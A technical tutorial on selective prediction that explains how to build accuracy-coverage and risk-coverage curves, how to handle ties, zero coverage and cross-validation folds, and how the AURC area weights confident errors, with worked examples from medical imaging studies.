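# Selective prediction: building accuracy-coverage curves, measuring their area and ranking models by them

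## Withholding uncertain predictions: the basic ideas

In selective prediction, a model withholds its answer on inputs where its confidence is too low. Researchers also call this classification with a reject option when the model sorts inputs into classes. The withheld inputs usually go to a person or to a slower, more expensive test. The model gives fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Describing such a model takes at least two numbers, its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). Both depend on the confidence threshold, so evaluators often plot one against the other as an accuracy-coverage curve and rank models by the area under it.

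Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how useful they are when they can withhold uncertain predictions. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared two classifiers on 917 images of single cells, each either normal or abnormal. One was a single neural network, and the other averaged the class probabilities of that network and a second one. Their accuracies were 96.6% and 97.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Albzour and Lam then sorted each model's predictions from most to least confident. The single network could classify 18.3% of the images before its first mistake, while the averaged model could classify 72.8%. A laboratory that wanted software to handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a specialist would therefore get much more help from the averaged model.

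Each of those two percentages depends on the position of a single mistake, so one confidently misread cell can change either of them substantially. The averaged model made fewer mistakes in total than the single network (25 against 31) but missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10). This matters in cancer screening, where a missed abnormality does far more harm than a false alarm.

Withholding uncertain predictions can also make a model useful even when it is less accurate than the human it would replace. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an AI system on mammograms from two German screening sites that were not involved in its development. When the system had to decide every exam, it found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women. The average radiologist found 87.2% and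 cleared 93.4%. In a simulation where the system decided only the exams it was confident about and radiologists decided the rest, the share of cancers found was 2.6 percentage points higher than for radiologists alone, and the share of healthy women cleared was 1.0 point higher. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a later version in routine screening of about 462,000 women. The system tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, flagged 1.5% as highly suspicious and left the rest unclassified. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They still read every exam and chose when to use the system, so the study is better evidence about AI as an aid to radiologists than about leaving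 the confident cases to a machine.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and selective risk

A classifier f takes an input x and returns a predicted label f(x). A confidence score κ(x) is higher when the model is more confident in that prediction, and is used here to decide which predictions to accept first. Some papers instead use an uncertainty score, which is equivalent but runs in the opposite direction (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). The evaluator picks a threshold t, and the model answers when κ(x) ≥ t and withholds its answer otherwise.

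On a test set with known labels, three quantities follow:

coverage = accepted predictions / all inputs

selective accuracy = correct accepted predictions / accepted predictions

selective risk = total loss on accepted predictions / accepted predictions

Loss is the penalty the evaluator assigns to a prediction. With right-or-wrong scoring, a mistake has loss 1 and a correct answer has loss 0, so selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. If the model accepts no predictions, coverage is zero, and selective risk and selective accuracy are undefined because calculating them would mean dividing by zero.

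Suppose, for example, that models A, B and C each label the same ten items, and that each model's predictions are ranked from most to least confident. If each model answers only the six items it is most confident about, its coverage is 0.6.

| Model | Positions of its errors | Accuracy on all ten | Selective accuracy at coverage 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 10 | 0.80 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| B | 8, 9, 10 | 0.70 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
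| C | 5, 6 | 0.80 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

B is the least accurate of the three models when it predicts on every input, but the most accurate at this threshold. A and C have the same overall accuracy, but their accuracies differ as soon as they can withhold predictions.

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and the common confidence scores summarise those probabilities. The simplest is the highest class probability. The margin is the gap between the top two. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes, measures how spread out the probabilities are, so low entropy means high confidence. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three scores are 0.7, 0.5 and about 0.80 (with natural logarithms). With two classes, all three scores rank inputs by confidence in the same order. With three or more, they can disagree. For example, (0.60, 0.40, 0) has a higher top probability than (0.55, 0.225,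 0.225) but a smaller margin.

More elaborate scores are computed by running the model several times and measuring how much its outputs vary. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) compared several on retinal photographs, measuring the share of images a model could answer while keeping its error rate on those images at or below 5%. For one network on glaucoma, using the highest class probability as the score allowed it to answer 43.7% of images. Variation across 20 altered copies of each image allowed 60.8%, and variation across five separately trained output layers allowed only 17.5%. Part of the gap arose because the repeated runs also changed the labels the model gave. For diabetic retinopathy, no method allowed more than 6.0%.

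### Completeness and reliability

Coverage, the share of cases the model answers, is also called completeness, and selective accuracy, its accuracy on those cases, is also called reliability. Similar terms are used in label ranking, the task of predicting an order of preference over a set of labels for each input. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, let a model leave a pair of labels unordered when the probability that one precedes the other is too close to one half. Completeness is then the share of pairs the model orders, so a model that orders two of the three pairs formed by three labels has a completeness of 2/3. Correctness is a rank correlation between the true order and the partial order the model predicts. Cheng and Hüllermeier observe that a model can avoid every mistake by refusing every decision, so neither measure means much without the other.

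"Coverage" and "reliability" both have other meanings in related work. In conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) writes the usual guarantee as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the set and 1 − α is the target, for instance 0.9. A set that lists every possible label has perfect coverage in this sense but gives a doctor no useful information. Jebeli and colleagues use "coverage" in both senses in one paper. Their conformal sets had coverage of roughly 86% to 95% across all the diseases, including retinopathy, but the share of retinopathy images the models could answer at a 5% error rate never exceeded 6.0%.

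A reliability diagram plots a model's accuracy against its confidence. It shows whether the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A model that is 80% accurate and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to withhold. If a model instead gives 0.99 to all its correct answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones, its scores separate the two perfectly even though it is badly calibrated. Calibration and ranking can also disagree in real models. In Albzour and Lam's study, the averaged model had the higher calibration error of the two (0.034 against 0.025) but was much better at ranking its wrong answers below its correct ones.

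### When withholding raises accuracy

Let a be a model's accuracy on all inputs and φ its coverage. Write a₁ for its accuracy on the accepted inputs and a₀ for the accuracy it would have had on the withheld ones. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, a = φa₁ + (1 − φ)a₀, and rearranging gives

a₁ − a = (1 − φ)(a₁ − a₀).

Withholding predictions raises accuracy exactly when the model is more accurate on the inputs it keeps than on those it withholds. If it withholds at random, both groups have the same expected accuracy, so a plot of expected accuracy against coverage is a flat line. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses this flat line as the baseline for a classifier whose accuracy rose from 93.33% on all cases to at least 95% on the most confident 70%.

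The brain-scan classifier in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) labelled 966 of 1,000 images correctly. A rule then withheld any prediction that met at least one of several warning conditions. It removed 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong. Accuracy was therefore 960/982, or 97.76%, on the accepted images and 6/18, or 33.3%, on the withheld ones. The formula multiplies this gap of 64.4 points by the withheld share, 0.018, which gives the observed gain of 1.16 points. Withholding 18 images at random would have caught fewer than one error on average, but the rule still left 22 of the original 34 errors among the accepted answers.

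Withholding predictions using a bad confidence score can lower accuracy. Model C's accuracy in the ten-item example drops from 0.80 to 0.67 at coverage 0.6, because all four items it withholds are ones it had right. The distinction between ambiguity and novelty in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) helps explain where scores go wrong. An input is ambiguous when classes overlap or the model cannot capture the boundary between them, and novel when it looks unlike anything in the training data. Class probabilities are a natural signal of ambiguity, since they tend to even out where classes overlap, but they can miss novelty because a classifier may extrapolate and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

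A rise in selective accuracy can also come mostly from one class. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026), a model tested on gastrointestinal images under a shift in resolution was 68.3% accurate on all cases and 85.2% accurate on the quarter where it was most confident. In that quarter, it correctly identified 98.5% of the normal cases but only 61.1% of the abnormal ones, so its confidence was mainly useful for identifying normal cases.

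### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used penalties to address how confident a model should be before it answers. The paper dealt with machines reading printed characters that wear or noise had corrupted. In 1970, a second paper by Chow set out the rejection rule now known as Chow's rule.

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and a withheld answer costs d. For a given input, let p be the probability that the model's best label is right. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p and withholding costs d, so answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ d, or

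p ≥ 1 − d.

The total expected loss is a sum over inputs, and the decision on one input does not affect the loss on another, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input minimises the total. When the model makes a prediction, the best label is the most probable one, because it has the smallest probability of error, 1 − p.

If d = 0.1, ten referrals to a doctor count as much as one mistake, and the model should answer when p is at least 0.9. Suppose five inputs have p equal to 0.99, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. Answering all of them has an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.96, and withholding all of them has a loss of 0.50. Under Chow's rule, the model answers the first two and withholds the other three, for an expected loss of 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.36. The expected selective accuracy is then 0.97, well above the threshold of 0.9, because the threshold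 is the minimum p for an accepted answer and most accepted answers have a much higher p. If d is 0.5 or more and there are only two classes, withholding never beats answering, since the more probable label always has a probability of at least one half.

The rule has the same form when some errors are worse than others. In the general version given by Franc and colleagues, the model answers when the smallest expected loss over the possible labels is below the loss from withholding. Suppose that calling an abnormal cell normal has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.2 and a referral 0.1, and that the cell is abnormal with probability q. Answering "normal" has an expected loss of q, so the model should do so when q is below 0.1. Answering "abnormal" has an expected loss of 0.2(1 − q), so the model should do so when q is above 0.5. It should refer cells with q in between to the specialist. The model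 therefore needs 90% certainty to call a cell normal but only 50% to call it abnormal, and a single threshold on the highest class probability cannot implement both requirements.

Chow's argument assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but a real model only estimates it. If the estimate is 0.95 for a group of inputs where the model is right only 80% of the time, the rule with d = 0.1 accepts answers with an average loss of 0.2, twice the loss of a referral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

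### Risk and coverage as the two quantities to trade

Many users cannot put a price on a withheld answer. Chow's 1957 paper already offered an alternative, which was to fix the rejection rate and minimise the error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, made this exchange the centre of the theory. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f predicts and the selection function g gives the probability of accepting the prediction on each input. A threshold on confidence is the special case in which g is always 0 or 1. Coverage is the expected value of g(X) over the population, and risk is the expected loss on accepted inputs:

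Φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / Φ(f, g)

The coverage and selective risk that an evaluator computes on a test set are estimates of these two quantities.

Chow had assumed that the probabilities were fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what a learner could guarantee from a finite set of training examples, focusing on the extreme case of zero risk. Their strategy for this case answers only where every candidate classifier that fits the training data gives the same label. If the correct classifier is among the candidates, these answers cannot be wrong, and no other strategy that guarantees zero risk achieves larger coverage. With a finite set of candidates, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of withheld inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With an infinite set, such as all linear classifiers, some input distributions force a learner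 that guarantees zero risk to withhold every prediction. These results assume noise-free labels and a perfect classifier among the candidates, conditions that medical images rarely meet. Later work has kept the definitions, which do not depend on those assumptions.

Franc and colleagues connected the two traditions by comparing three goals: minimising total loss when each withheld prediction carries a given penalty, maximising coverage while selective risk stays under a limit, and minimising selective risk while coverage stays above a limit. For any fixed classifier, all three lead to the same kind of policy, which accepts inputs in order of increasing expected loss and stops at a cutoff. If several inputs tie at the cutoff, the policy may accept some of them at random. Only the position of the cutoff depends on the goal. Users who set a penalty and users who set an error limit therefore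 both need a confidence score that puts the inputs in the right order.

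## Building an accuracy-coverage curve from a set of predictions

An accuracy-coverage curve gives a model's selective accuracy at every coverage it can reach on a test set. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, defines the matching risk-coverage curve as the path that coverage and risk trace as the confidence threshold moves through its range. In practice the evaluator does not have to try out thresholds. Lowering the threshold accepts predictions in order of confidence, so sorting them once gives the whole curve:

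1. Fix the predictions and scores. For each of the n test inputs, record the predicted label and its confidence score.
2. Sort the predictions from most to least confident.
3. Mark each prediction 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Free-text answers need a marking rule, which can itself make mistakes.)
4. For every k from 1 to n, compute the accuracy of the k most confident predictions.
5. Plot that accuracy against coverage, k/n.

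If cᵢ is the mark of the i-th most confident prediction, the height of the curve at coverage k/n is

aₖ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / k.

A running total of the marks gives every aₖ in one pass. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points to a software library that does this instead of evaluating each subset from scratch, and its computing time grows as n log n.

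The test inputs in step 1 should not have been used to train the model or tune the score. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used separate sets of images for training a classifier, choosing among its saved versions, fitting the confidence scores and setting thresholds, and kept another 10,000 images for the final test. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) studied a setting where people label some of the test inputs and the model then learns from them. Its formulas exclude those inputs from both accuracy and coverage.

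Some papers plot the same curve with the horizontal axis reversed. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) puts the share of rejected inputs on that axis, so full coverage is at the left.

### The ten-item example

For models A (errors at positions 2 and 10), B (8, 9 and 10) and C (5 and 6), the procedure gives these selective accuracies:

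| k | Coverage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

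At k = 5, for instance, four of A's five answers are right, so its accuracy is 0.8. The last row is each model's ordinary accuracy. A's curve crosses B's at coverage 0.8, so neither model is better at every coverage.

B's score ranks all of B's right answers above its wrong ones, so no other score could raise B's curve at any coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) describes this ideal ordering for a classifier that is wrong on 29% of its inputs. With this ordering, the classifier would make no errors until coverage reached 0.71, and its accuracy would then fall to 0.71 at full coverage.

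### Why the curve is jagged and can rise

Accepting one more prediction changes the height of the curve by

aₖ − aₖ₋₁ = (cₖ − aₖ₋₁) / k.

The prediction at position k can therefore move the curve by at most 1/k. A's error at position 2 lowers its curve by 0.5, while its error at position 10 lowers it by 0.089. Swapping A's first two predictions would make its curve start at 0 instead of 1 but leave it unchanged from k = 2 onwards.

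A larger test set confines this instability to lower coverages but doesn't remove it. With 10,000 inputs, the point at coverage 0.001 is computed from only ten predictions. If the model's true accuracy on such inputs is 0.9, the standard error of that point is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 0.095. At coverage 0.1, with 1,000 predictions and the same accuracy, it is about 0.009.

The formula also shows that the curve rises after every right answer, unless it is already at 1. A's curve rises from k = 2 to k = 9, and C's from k = 6 to the end. With a large test set, the individual steps are too small to see, and the curve rises wherever the model is more accurate on the next inputs than on those already accepted.

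*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) gives a condition under which the accuracy-coverage curve only rises or only falls. The condition concerns the confidence of each prediction, with a minus sign added if the prediction is wrong. Suppose these values have a symmetric distribution, and the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution. Raising the threshold then steadily improves accuracy if the model is right on at least half of all inputs, and steadily lowers it otherwise. In the second case the distribution is centred below zero, so very confident wrong answers outnumber very confident right ones. The same threshold can therefore raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on a group where it is usually wrong.

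An accuracy below one half is not enough to make the curve fall this way. In *Improving the accuracy of automated labeling of specimen images datasets*, Bateux, Koss and colleagues (2024) tested an existing classifier that chooses among 8,142 species. It was right on 44% of all images. Its confidence was at least 0.99 on 15% of the images, and it was right on 93% of those. The symmetric model does not describe this classifier, because its confident answers were mostly right.

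Rises and dips in the curve matter when an evaluator uses it to find where a model meets a target accuracy. Bateux and colleagues pick thresholds this way, reasoning that accuracy generally rises with the threshold. Model A meets a target of 0.85 at k = 1 and from k = 7 to 9, but misses it from k = 2 to 6 and at k = 10. Chen and colleagues define coverage at a target accuracy as the largest coverage that meets the target, which gives 0.9 for A. A program that starts at the lowest coverage and stops at the first failure would return 0.1.

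### The score is a separate choice from the classifier

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) describes a selective classifier as a classifier combined with a confidence scoring function and a threshold. An evaluator can reorder the predictions without changing any of them by changing only the scoring function.

Suppose a three-class classifier gives image A the probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and image B the probabilities (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). It predicts the first class for both. Ranking by highest probability puts A first, at 0.60 to B's 0.55. Ranking by the margin between the top two classes puts B first, because its margin is 0.32 and A's is 0.21. Ranking by entropy, lowest first, puts A first again, because its entropy is about 0.72 and B's is about 1.00. The image ranked first is accepted first.

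If the classifier got only the first image wrong, the highest probability gives a curve that rises from 0 to 0.5, and the margin gives one that falls from 1 to 0.5. Curves always meet at full coverage when the predicted labels are the same.

By Chow's rule, the highest probability is the score to use here, but only if the probabilities are accurate. When they are just estimates, the evaluator has to compare the scores on labelled data. Gogulapati compared five scores on a classifier of small photographs that was right on 92.92% of the test set. When one right and one wrong prediction were drawn at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 92% of the time if confidence was measured by the highest probability or by entropy. This fell to 82% for a score based on how far an image's internal representation lay from typical examples of its predicted class. Gogulapati trained the classifier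 only once, so the tiny difference between the highest probability and entropy is weak evidence that either is better, but the gap between those two and the distance score is large.

Some scores change the predictions, as in Jebeli and colleagues' repeated runs. The curves then end at different accuracies, and the evaluator is comparing two classifiers as well as two scores.

### Tied scores

Sorting by score doesn't determine the order of predictions with equal scores. Ties are common when a network's probabilities round to exactly 1 or when the score can take only a few values. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) tried to reproduce a study in which a language model solved 300 maths problems step by step. The score was a yes-or-no flag for whether the model's uncertainty about the final answer fell or held steady at every step. The flag was "yes" for 221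 problems and "no" for 79. A threshold on this flag can therefore produce only two points at which any answers are accepted. Accepting only the "yes" answers gives 68.8% accuracy at a coverage of 0.737, and accepting every answer gives 63.0% accuracy at full coverage.

If the evaluator still plots a point for every item, the order of items within each tied group determines the curve's shape between the real points. Many sorting routines keep tied items in the order of the data file. If the file lists the easy items first, the curve overstates how well the score ranks the items.

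Averaging over all possible orders removes this accident. Suppose the model has already accepted s predictions, E of them wrong, and the next m predictions are tied, with e of them wrong. After accepting j of the tied predictions in random order, its expected accuracy is

1 − (E + j·e/m) / (s + j).

Suppose model C gave the same score to the predictions at positions 4, 5 and 6, of which one is right and two are wrong. Before them come three right answers, so s = 3, E = 0, m = 3 and e = 2. The possible orders and their average give:

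| k | Right answer first | Right answer last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.733 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Gogulapati averages over orders in this way. Kuboyama (2026) does the same for a related curve in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* Cochran approximates the average by breaking ties at random 50 times.

Another approach is to plot only the points that a threshold can reach. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) does this, after finding that an older program added considerable noise by treating each tied item as a separate step. Joining the reachable points with straight lines gives slightly different values from averaging. For model C, the line from 1.000 at k = 3 to 0.667 at k = 6 gives 0.889 at k = 4 and 0.778 at k = 5, where averaging gives 0.833 and 0.733. Whenever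 accuracy falls across a tied group, a straight line overstates it. Averaging is better when the evaluator needs a value at every coverage, and it corresponds to a rule that a system could follow, accepting tied inputs at random until it reaches the target coverage.

### The value at zero coverage

Selective accuracy has no value when the model accepts nothing, but software often needs a number there to complete the curve. Published conventions conflict:

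- Chen and colleagues set accuracy to 1.
- *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) sets it to 0.
- *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* repeats the value at the lowest coverage the model can reach.
- Gogulapati leaves it undefined.

When the evaluator joins the points with straight lines, changing the accuracy at zero coverage from 0 to 1 adds half the coverage of the first real point to the area under the curve. Without ties, this is 1/(2n), or 0.05 for ten items and 0.00005 for 10,000. Ties can make it far larger: for the yes-or-no flag, whose first real point is at coverage 0.737, the difference would be about 0.37. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found a related fault in another older program, which let risk drop to zero to the left of the first real point. This favoured scores with many ties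 at the top, because they were credited with perfect accuracy over the longest unmeasured stretch.

The safest plot starts at the first measured point and leaves the space to its left empty. If a program requires a value at zero coverage, repeating the first measured accuracy avoids inventing a success or failure.

### The coverage grid

The procedure above places points at coverage 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. As *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes, coverage moves in these equal steps only if there are no ties. Other papers start from a list of thresholds. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) sweeps the threshold from 0 to 1 and keeps the points where the model answers at least once.

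Equally spaced thresholds can give unequally spaced coverages. Bateux and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide whether a dried plant specimen was in flower. Raising its minimum confidence from 0.50 to 0.75 rejected 19% of the images, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 rejected another 33%. A grid with thresholds 0.1 apart would put few points on the part of the curve where accuracy is highest, and they would be joined by a straight line. Using the observed scores as thresholds avoids this, and is equivalent to sorting the predictions by score.

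Rounding can change the measured accuracy in small test sets. For a requested coverage c, Gogulapati accepts c × n predictions, rounded up. At coverage 0.75 in the ten-item example, model B has an accuracy of 0.875 on the eight accepted predictions. Rounding down to seven would give 1.000.

The evaluator also needs to state where the grid starts and ends, especially when computing an area. Albzour and Lam run theirs from 1/n to 1 and divide the area by the width of that range, which makes it slightly larger. Stopping short of full coverage can have a bigger effect. Cochran could not tell whether the original study had used the full range or stopped at coverage 0.737, and so computed the area under the risk-coverage curve both ways, where lower is better. For one model on a set of school maths problems, a score based on uncertainty at the final step did better than the yes-or-no flag over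 the full range (0.126 against 0.131), but worse up to coverage 0.737 (0.119 against 0.110).

### Pooling cross-validation folds

In cross-validation, the evaluator splits the data into parts, or folds, and trains a new model for each fold on all the others. Every item then gets a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The scores come from different models and may be on different scales, so sorting all the predictions in one list may rank them incorrectly.

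Albzour and Lam used five folds and adjusted each fold's confidences by temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, the highest probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)), where z is the gap between the two raw outputs. Changing T can change how images from different folds rank by confidence, though it never changes the ranking within a fold. Suppose an image in one fold has z = 1.5 and T = 0.5, and an image in another has z = 2 and T = 1. Their confidences are about 0.95 and 0.88, so the image with the smaller gap ranks higher.

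If every fold were perfectly calibrated, the adjusted confidences would be comparable and pooling would do no harm. But Albzour and Lam had only about 110 images per fold for fitting T, and the fitted values varied between folds. The results depended heavily on how they combined the folds:

| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | Mean of five folds | All folds pooled |
|---|---|---|
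| Single network | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Average of two networks | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |

Pooling made the single network look worse and the averaged model look slightly better. The single network's area was about twice the averaged model's when averaged over the folds, and 3.6 times as large when pooled. The averaged model had the smaller area either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Each model's coverage before its first mistake also comes from the pooled list, where one fold with inflated confidences could have pushed one of its errors close to the front.

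It is usually better to build a curve for each fold and average the accuracies at matching coverages. Each curve then describes a single model with a single confidence scale, which is what a user would deploy. Albzour and Lam based their statistical tests on the separate folds and used the pooled curves only for illustration. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that papers and software packages combine folds in incompatible ways even for common measures such as accuracy, and seldom discuss the details. Anyone publishing a curve should therefore say whether they pooled the folds or averaged them.

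## What the area under the curve measures

The area under an accuracy-coverage curve condenses the whole curve into one number, so evaluators can rank models without first choosing a threshold. Most papers report the area under the matching risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed in 2018 as a measure of confidence scores. Sort the n test items from most to least confident, and let rₖ be the selective risk of the first k. Then

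AURC = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

The area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUACC) is the same average, but of selective accuracy instead of risk. With right-or-wrong scoring, AUACC = 1 − AURC. A good model has a low AURC and a high AUACC.

In the ten-item example, model A's selective risks are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 and so on, ending at 0.2 at full coverage. They add up to 2.029, so their mean, which is A's AURC, is 0.203.

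| Model | Accuracy on all ten | AURC | AUACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.203 | 0.797 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.065 | 0.935 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.149 | 0.851 |

B has the best area despite having the lowest accuracy. A and C are equally accurate, but C's area is about a quarter smaller.

### An average over coverages

Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when someone draws a target coverage uniformly at random and sets the threshold to match. AUACC is the expected selective accuracy under the same draw.

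Chen and colleagues used AUACC as their main measure because a sensible target for accuracy or coverage differs between datasets. In one test, they applied a classifier trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and people labelled 100 of the photographs to help it adapt. Their method reached an AUACC of 88.84%, compared with 79.36% for earlier work, so its average accuracy across all coverage levels was about 9.5 points higher.

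Few deployments resemble such a draw. The mammography system that Eisemann and colleagues studied ran at a single setting, where it classified about 58% of exams. A hospital whose specialists can review at most a fifth of all cases needs a coverage of at least 0.8, so a model's accuracy at coverage 0.1 is irrelevant to it. Averaging the selective risk over coverages 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 gives 0.145 for A, 0.216 for B and 0.224 for C. For this hospital, A is the best of the three models, although it has the worst AURC.

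The uniform draw makes more sense for a developer who releases a model to unknown users with very different needs, or for a study that compares confidence scores in general. Traub and colleagues similarly recommend using a fixed threshold to judge a particular application and the area under a curve to develop methods.

Even with many unknown users, their coverages may be far from uniformly distributed. Suppose users follow Chow's rule and a model gives 90% of its answers a confidence above 0.9. Every user who sets the penalty for a withheld answer at 0.1 or more then gets coverage of at least 0.9.

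### A weighted count of errors

The same area can be split up by error instead of by coverage. A wrong answer at position j belongs to every accepted set of size j or larger. It adds 1/k to the selective risk of the set of size k, so its total contribution to AURC is

(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n).

For ten items, an error contributes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
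| Contribution | 0.293 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.010 |

A's errors at positions 2 and 10 contribute 0.193 + 0.010 = 0.203 to its AURC, and B's three errors contribute 0.034 + 0.021 + 0.010 = 0.065. The error at position 2 accounts for 95% of A's AURC. Swapping a wrong answer at position j with a right answer just below it lowers AURC by 1/(nj), which is 0.1 at the top of the list but only 0.011 at position 9.

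Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the equivalent weight for an unlimited supply of test items. Let G(x) be the confidence percentile of input x, meaning the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than that of x. Assume that no two inputs tie. The derivation has four steps:

1. Draw an input x̃ at random and use its confidence as the threshold. The percentile of a random input is uniform between 0 and 1, so this amounts to drawing the coverage uniformly. AURC is the expected selective risk at this threshold, or the average over x̃ of E[ℓ(x) · 1{κ(x) ≥ κ(x̃)}] / P(κ(x′) ≥ κ(x̃)). Here ℓ(x) is the loss on x, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
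2. Swap the order of the two averages. The loss on x does not depend on x̃, so AURC = E[α(x) · ℓ(x)], where the weight α(x) is the average over x̃ of 1{κ(x) ≥ κ(x̃)} / P(κ(x′) ≥ κ(x̃)).
3. The denominator is the coverage at the threshold, 1 − G(x̃). The numerator removes every threshold above the confidence of x, which leaves those with G(x̃) ≤ G(x).
4. Write t for G(x̃). Since t is uniform, α(x) is the integral of 1/(1 − t) from 0 to G(x), which is

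α(x) = −ln(1 − G(x)).

This agrees with the sum for a finite test set, because an item at position j of n has 1 − G close to j/n, and 1/j + … + 1/n is close to ln(n/j) unless j is very small.

The weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with confident errors weighted more heavily. An error at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6. The most confident tenth of the items carry 33% of the total weight, and the least confident half carry only 15%. In a test set of n items, the most confident item has a weight of Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.9 for 10 items and 9.8 for 10,000.

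The extra weight follows from the uniform draw. A coverage of 1% influences the average as much as a coverage of 99%, although it involves 99 times fewer answers, so each of those few answers has a large effect on the average.

The weight AURC gives to confident errors also makes it sensitive to mistakes in the labels. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of two models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the images were highly ambiguous or had wrong labels. This is part of their case for AUGRC, a different area that gives confident errors less weight.

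One mislabelled image could have reversed the ranking of two models in the Pap smear study by Albzour and Lam. With all folds pooled, their averaged model had an AURC of 0.0020 on 917 images, and the single network had 0.0072. If the image on which the averaged model was most confident had been mislabelled, that model's AURC would have risen by H₉₁₇/917, or about 0.008, to 0.010, above the single network's. The weighting also matters without any labelling mistake, since the first of the single network's 31 errors, at position 169, contributes about a quarter of its area.

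### Accuracy and ordering

AURC depends on how many errors a model makes and where its confidence score ranks them. Two reference orderings help separate these factors.

Let e be the error rate on all inputs. If the inputs are ordered at random, the expected curve is flat at e, so the expected AURC is also e.

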